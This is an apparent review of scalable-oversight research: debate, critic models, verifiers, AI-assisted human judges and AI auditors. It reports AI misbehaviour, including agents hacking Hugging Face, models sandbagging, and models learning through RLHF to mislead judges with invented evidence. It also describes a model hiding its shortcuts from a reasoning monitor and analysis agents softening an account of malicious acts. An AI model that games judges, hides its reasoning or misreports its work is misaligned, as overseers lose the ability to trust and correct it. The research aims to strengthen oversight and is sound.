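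The two kinds of debate also depend on different gaps in knowledge, one between the debaters and the other between the debaters and the judge. Copies of one model that read the same question have little new information to share, but a debater who has read a text that the judge can't see has a lot. That was the setting in which Kenton and colleagues found that debate had a clear advantage over the judge working alone. Ferreira and colleagues likewise note that research on oversight finds debate's clearest benefits where one side has more information.

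It follows that the poor record of multi-agent debate against voting is not evidence against judged debate.

### A separate model for oversight

Some researchers want to train a different model for oversight. In July 2026, Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, published *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026). The paper proposes a model that answers questions about another AI system, the subject model. Such questions include whether the subject model pursues a goal that it would deny if asked, and whether it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on some tasks.

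The plan turns each question into a short computer program that runs an experiment. For sandbagging, the program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the subject model twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A third model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program then reports whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

Transluce would run many such experiments and train the oversight model to predict some of their results from others. For example, given that the rating dropped, the model might have to infer the kind of task. If it learns to do this well, a person can ask where the subject model sandbags, get a suggested kind of task and the program, and run the program to check. The target is about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or roughly a billion examples. Further training would reward the oversight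 model for finding rare behaviours and teach it to translate ordinary questions into programs.

Steinhardt writes that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", which is true only in the narrow sense that it records what each program returned. The model that rates the replies can make mistakes, and the program may not capture what the person wanted to know. For instance, a fall in ratings might mean that the label made the subject model more cautious, not that it was hiding its skill. The plan therefore has people rate whether the programs match their questions.

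The aim changes what the model learns. A company that wants better code trains a model on code, whereas Transluce would train one on experiments about another model's behaviour. In an earlier essay, *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, Steinhardt argues that general chatbots won't become superhuman overseers until AI systems are superhuman in general, which would be too late. Training on specialized data might produce such overseers sooner. As evidence, he cites a model that Transluce built from Llama-8B to describe which inputs activate a given neuron. It did this better than GPT-4, which was probably more than ten times as large.

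That comparison shows that specialization can make up for size on a narrow task, but not that a small model could detect deception by a far more capable one. A commenter also asked whether the explainer had merely learned to get high scores from its grader. Steinhardt replied that the score measured how well the descriptions predicted real activity in the network, but conceded that the explainer was probably also adapting somewhat to the model that made the predictions.

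The 2026 plan describes tests for each stage but reports no results. Transluce would start with models of one to eight billion parameters on single tasks, then check whether training on about 100 tasks at once improves performance on each. If it doesn't, the case for one general oversight model becomes much weaker.

### When the critic becomes the reward

A critic can serve both aims when developers use its verdicts as a training signal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a more capable model. They concluded that rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning and many proofs have no final answer to check.

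They therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could give 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0.5, cite a flaw that didn't exist and still earn the full reward.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier listed were real and justified its score. After the verifier trained with this check, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate. The change would not have helped a developer who needed only a score, but it made the listed flaws more reliable for anyone who had to act on them, whether a mathematician or a model revising its proof.

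The verifier then provided the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, because it had tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Most of its reward was for the proof, and the rest was for assessing it honestly and accurately. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to detect, and the researchers used these proofs to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds, automatic checks replaced the experts who had labelled the proofs. With a lot of computation for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

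Other developers reward only the verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier for coding agents. The verifier earns +1 if its yes or no matches the result of software tests and −1 otherwise, whatever reasons it gives. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic that guesses will be right half the time, so this kind of training rewards many badly reasoned critiques. When the researchers corrected for this, the model could become better at both criticizing and writing answers. Sound reasons may therefore be worth training for even if no person reads them.

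Developers can also select critiques purely for their effect on a model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model rewrites its answer after reading a weak model's critique, and the critique enters the training data only if the new answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. This filter needs questions with known answers, and it doesn't test whether the critique would help a person. A few words that prompt a strong model to use the right method could pass, even though they might mean nothing to a human judge.

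A critic can even stand in for experiments. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained one to predict whether a proposed machine-learning idea would improve results. It then used the majority of several predictions as the only reward for training a model to propose ideas, without testing any of the ideas during that training. On the two reported tasks, the model's proposals generally improved as training went on. A human researcher could have used the same critic to decide which ideas to test first. This lends some support to the objection that scalable oversight is capabilities research.

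## Does assistance make human judges more accurate?

A critic or a debate helps oversight only if people judge more accurately after using it. In several experiments since 2022 they did, though the size of the gain varied with what the judges already knew and how much of the assistant's own opinion they saw. Some kinds of help made judges less accurate.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In sandwiching, non-experts work with a model and experts check only the result. Cotra intended it as practice for supervising models with more knowledge than anyone who could check them. If the result falls short, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because no experts will be able to catch mistakes once models surpass them.

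Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2022. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Not counting two unusually strong participants, four people answered exam questions from MMLU, and four others answered questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%.

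| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than its best result alone on both tasks, so they were doing more than copying its answers. According to their notes, they learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, they asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For questions about stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

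Assistance also made the judges more confident. On exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Even among the answers with the highest confidence in the group's vote, 19% were wrong.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in that participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which strategies worked. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. A more important limitation is that the assistant was trying to be helpful, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the assistant argues for a wrong answer.

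### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In a judged debate, one side usually argues for a wrong answer. The first experiments with human judges, two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, found that debates did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions. One study used single-turn debates and the other used two-turn debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe these as short debates without full access to information.

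In 2023, researchers at New York University got a better result by hiding the story from the judge (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). The debaters could read the story and quote short passages from it, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges in 413 sessions. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

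Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. These accuracies correspond to reward gaps of 0.68 and 0.48, so by Rad and colleagues' rule, training on the consultancy verdicts would take about 40% more steps than training on the debate verdicts. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. The researchers expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes, though they concede that dishonest debaters would improve too.

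When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The result for human debaters is also open to doubt, because the difference was only just statistically significant and the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates.

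In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate about texts that the judge couldn't see. The debates helped human judges substantially, according to Carro and colleagues, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Supporters of debate hope for this result because it suggests that skill at arguing helps the honest side more.

#### Why hiding the text flatters debate

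A judge who can't see the text has no basis for an initial opinion. In the New York experiment, judges' initial confidence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Assistance can make such a judge much more accurate, with no risk of changing a correct initial opinion to a wrong one.

Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and debate settles half of the questions the judge would otherwise guess on. A judge who knows nothing gets 50 right alone and 75 with debate, a gain of 25. A judge who already knows 60 of the answers gets 80 right alone and 90 with debate, a gain of only 10, although the debates are just as good. If this judge also abandons 10 correct answers because of clever arguments, the gain is zero.

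Because the judge can't see the text, the debaters are also the judge's only source of information. Some of the benefit comes from the verified quotations, and a judge who could search the text might have found the same passages without the debaters. The set-up is a fair model of judging questions about a document that is too long for anyone to read, but a poor model of cases where the judge can read a proof but not follow it, or already has an opinion on the subject.

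### Reviewing code with a critic

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested assistance on real work with the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes reviewing a program. Some started with a blank form and others with comments from CriticGPT, which they could keep, edit or delete. Each program had a known bug that either an earlier rater had found or a contractor had planted, usually after checking that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

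CriticGPT alone caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone. For bugs that earlier raters had found, other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who wrote them. They preferred CriticGPT's review to an unaided person's 63% of the time, and an assisted person's review to an unaided person's 60% of the time. OpenAI announced the second figure as people with help outperforming people without it "60% of the time". This is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference, and it concerns the quality of the reviews, not the accuracy of a verdict.

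Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT were about as thorough in finding bugs as CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer false alarms than it did, though more than unaided people. This fits how they worked, since they deleted many of CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. When CriticGPT alone was set to raise as few false alarms as the assisted reviewers, it was less thorough than they were.

The critic reported problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. For 24% of these reports, reviewers agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without a critic marked down only 6% of such answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious cases. But that selection helps a developer decide where to spend people's time.

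An experiment in the paper's appendix measured the accuracy of human judges directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that didn't, without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, while the critic had only one attempt at explaining what was wrong. The result is relevant to oversight because a model in training also makes many attempts, and training rewards those that fool the judge.

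By 2025, OpenAI considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. The code reviewer that followed can look through a whole project and run programs. GPT-5.1-Codex, the programming version, found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. Programmers act on about half of the reviewer's comments, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those bugs they would have caught alone.

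### Checking facts with an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the accuracy of verdicts on a much larger scale. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers voted on whether each sentence was accurate, and their votes served as the answer key. The judges were recruited online and had no special training in fact-checking.

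The researchers also trained a Gemini 1.5 Pro model to check facts. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

#### Sending people the doubtful cases

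The AI alone was more accurate than people working without help, so a developer who had to choose between them would have chosen the AI. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, while the 475 unaided people averaged 75.1%. A majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

Combining the two worked better because the AI was less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's vote. The researchers therefore used the people's vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638. The AI got about 1,513 of the 1,638 right and people got about 200 of the 280, for a total of 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%.

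This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and if people stay accurate on the sentences where its confidence is low. If the AI had been equally confident in its correct and incorrect verdicts, the researchers couldn't have known which sentences to pass to people.

#### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. They recruited ten groups, with an average of 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual people on the 280 doubtful sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

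| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues count this as over-reliance only when people do worse than they would have done alone, because unaided people also misjudge many of these sentences. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall improvement over no help was not statistically significant.

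People who saw only search results and quotations gained eight points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. The AI did the tedious work of finding relevant passages, but people still had to decide what the passages meant. The AI's sources could be sound even when its conclusion was wrong. Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference, so selecting the quotations helped too.

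People also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence, without any reasoning, even though the confidence figure was fairly accurate and was always low for these sentences. Warnings that the assistant could be wrong did not prevent this over-reliance. In a separate test, people were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Even with that incentive, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

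One group saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This simple form of debate prevented over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, which was 64.9%. The researchers point out that the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, and that the two analyses together were twice as long as any other kind of help. People may have stopped reading because of the length.

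Jain and colleagues then gave the search results and quotations to a larger group of 264 people to get enough ratings for a vote. Their vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The AI alone made about 236 mistakes, compared with 205 when combined with unaided people and 167 when combined with assisted people.

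#### What practice changed

Practice may explain part of that last improvement. The people whose judgments produced the 91.3% could have taken part in the earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. A third round, with about 470 people in each of four groups, allowed a fairer comparison. By then unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences.

Assistance no longer helped these practised raters. Combining the AI with unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when people saw search results and quotations. On the doubtful sentences, people who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, were 70.0% accurate, compared with 74.1% for unaided people.

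Sending doubtful cases to people helped in both the first and the third round, so it has better support than assisting them. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The result also means that, for a company that employs raters for months, a successful trial with beginners is weak evidence that the tool will help experienced staff.

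### Debate with people who already have an opinion

Jain and colleagues got their weak result for debate with an AI that wasn't trained to argue, and the New York judges had no prior opinions. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments that tested debate under different conditions with 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements, one of them true, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each experiment, they arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

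Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancies with a single Claude, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

Some of the gain from debate may be due to the low starting point. With two options, people who ignored the debate and guessed would have risen from 41% to 50% on average. The final scores for debate and consultancy are only nine points apart, which is a small difference for groups of this size. A second group that read debates before discussing them improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it is some evidence that the effect is real.

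Across these two groups, people who were more confident after a debate were more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore discard low-confidence verdicts, but would have fewer verdicts to use.

Combining judges' answers by vote also improved accuracy. When the researchers weighted the answers of several judges by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, a weighted vote added about nine points on the stories but less than three on the exam questions. On the doubtful sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, a vote was about nine points more accurate than assisted individuals, a larger gain than the assistance had produced. Voting is expensive, though, because several people have to judge every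 answer.

#### AI judges in place of people

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models as judges, without first giving them any belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
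| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and the small Gemma model were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. Debate removed about 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 28% of the human judges' errors. The table shows that the effect depends on the judge, and that most of these models already knew the answers. Debate therefore had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to overturn, as with the judge in the earlier example who knew 60 answers out of 100.

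To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers also instructed them to hold a wrong belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told a model to answer from the assigned point of view but to give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons. The model may simply have been deciding which instruction to follow, a conflict that a person with a mistaken belief doesn't face.

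Many debate experiments, including those of Kenton and colleagues, use weak models as judges because people are slow and expensive. The October results are evidence against using such experiments to predict how people would perform. A protocol that fails with one model as judge may still help people, and one that succeeds may depend on how that model handles arguments. Experiments with AI judges are direct evidence about oversight in which an AI system gives the verdicts. For oversight by people, they can help researchers choose which protocols to try, but those protocols still have to be tested with people.

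Discussion among judges also affects people and models differently. It left the human judges' accuracy almost unchanged. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, as judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models became more accurate after discussion.

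### When AI reads the evidence for people

In all of these experiments, people could look at the answer, the debate or the quotations themselves. In a 2026 investigation, there was too much to read. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had cooperated in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to find out how the agents had behaved. They had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

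In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer substantially to the agents.

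The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second agent to review the case, and it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

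METR's investigators faced a harder version of the problem in the fact-checking study, where people did best when they saw evidence without the AI's opinion. They couldn't fully separate the two, because choosing a few passages out of thousands of pages requires an opinion about what matters. A misleading selection is also harder to detect than a wrong verdict, since the passages are genuine. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents' help.

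In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave models transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour in an earlier project. With false alarms limited to 5%, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage their work, so spontaneous cases may look different.

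When misbehaviour is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% can mean that most flagged transcripts are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the AI auditor flags 80 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. People then have to read 575 transcripts instead of 10,000, but only about one in seven of those contains sandbagging, and the auditor has missed 20 cases.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are much better suited to estimating how common misbehaviour is than to catching every case. The arithmetic supports them. The auditor flagged 5.75% of the transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates, the same quantity as the reward gap, gives

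(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

which is the true share of 1%. The correction requires accurate values for both rates, and Hall and Thompson could measure them only because people had already read and labelled the transcripts.

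## Does the judge's signal survive training?

In nearly all of these experiments, the judges assessed existing model answers, and their verdicts had no effect on later ones. Once a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the model learns to produce more of whatever answers the judge accepts. The judge's accuracy on the old answers may then be a poor guide to accuracy on the new ones.

### How training finds a judge's weak spot

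The first judge in the original worked example accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. That 60% could be an average: if half of the model's 300 wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, the judge might accept 30% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the polished ones. A polished error would then earn an average reward of 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a right answer.

Suppose the developer trains the model to produce the same mix of answers as the judge accepted, then repeats the process. The 740 answers accepted in the first round consist of 560 right answers, 45 clumsy errors and 135 polished errors, so after one round the model is right 75.7% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for further rounds.

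| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 60% | 74.0% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 75% | 78.8% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 84% | 80.9% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 72.1% | 90% | 82.7% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 59.0% | 90% | 84.1% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 30.7% | 90% | 86.9% | −0.10 |

As in the earlier example of a misconception that the judge and model share, training first removes the errors the judge can detect, so the model improves for two rounds. Then the reward gap turns negative and polished errors start to replace right answers. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who sees only the verdicts would think the model was still improving after 20 rounds. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the signal instead of doing the task.

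Polished errors can come to outnumber right answers even if they are rare at the start. If one answer in 10,000 were a polished error, a test on 1,000 answers would probably contain none. But the ratio of polished errors to right answers grows by an eighth every round, so polished errors would be the more common of the two after about 75 rounds. Real training can also lead a model to make errors it had never made before.

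### Learning to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on human judges. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option QuALITY questions and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote Python programs for programming problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem.

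The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One was trained to imitate human judgments of such arguments, collected by Khan and colleagues. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to any question. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. This measure's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

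Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They could consult the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten computer science and engineering students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often.

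| Task and training signal | Approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to harder questions. In the first row, judges ended up wrong more often than they would have been by random guessing.

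Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was convincing. Incorrect programs also became harder to read, so judges relied more on tests. After training, these programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, whereas before they typically failed the first. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) but still made more mistakes.

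When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model did get better at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. The size of the effect is less certain in other settings because the models were small, the judges were in a hurry, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or expertise would have protected the judges. The training signal for programming also left out most of the official tests, though it was modelled on what people check.

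A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing at spotting bad programs from ordinary RLHF. A similar method had been almost perfect when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write bad programs.

### Fixed judges and judges that keep learning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key. The trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with the truth.

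By contrast, training on an AI verifier's verdicts greatly improved the proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, the model described earlier. The difference may be that its developers kept retraining the verifier, whereas the source of the reward never changed in the 2024 experiments and the DeepMind baseline. Retraining can keep the reward gap positive, but only if developers have experts or automatic checks that can reliably label the new errors.

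### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A judge can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where the model may openly discuss taking a shortcut. Training can destroy this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

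According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

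If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the tell-tale words would have shown a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

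But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models that learned to exploit their rewards. In runs that included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model learned to cheat while producing reasoning that falsely described a real attempt to solve the problem.

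### Training answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weak judge can check, a quality OpenAI researchers call legibility. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce it. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and had a program check its final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before training.

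This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that a model trained on correctness misled people less than one trained on a flawed signal. An accurate reward gives a model no incentive to make wrong answers convincing or right answers clear.

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to reward clarity. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a small model that scores them. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an equal number of each. They then freeze the verifier and train the prover, instructing it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" on each problem. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are right when it was told to be helpful and wrong when it was told to be sneaky. In the next round, the verifier also trains on these new solutions.

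The reward that worked best gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, even if the answer was right or wrong as the prover's role required. A version that prioritized giving the required answer over being convincing worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style without learning to find errors.

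Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computation could still learn, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

People took no part in the training, but they also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the original model's, even though the prover solved substantially more problems. In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. Both results suggest that solutions that confuse a small model also tend to confuse people who are short of time.

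*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of OpenAI's helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only on correctness. For every 1,000 problems, the developer gives up about 200 correct answers so that people can better judge the rest.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. During training, the translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing, since otherwise it would learn to make the solver's mistakes look correct. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Accuracy was only 22.3% in their version of the original game.

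The paper didn't test whether people could check the translations more easily, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit survives. It also acknowledges that its version of the original game may have done badly partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing the proof. A translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver reached it, so a reader who wants to know whether the solver took a shortcut would still need the original reasoning.

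All of these experiments relied on known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover. Developers would have to hope that a habit of writing clearly carries over to questions nobody can answer.

### Training models to debate

Debate training doesn't need an answer key because it rewards debaters for winning. But learning to win may make debaters more informative, or it may just make them better at exploiting the judge.

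In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. They had trained the judge on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

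At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate from both and recorded how confident the judge was in the debater's side at the end. They trained the debater to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, up from 31% before this training. When the trained debater debated itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the untrained debater, which corresponds to an increase of 0.08 in the reward gap.

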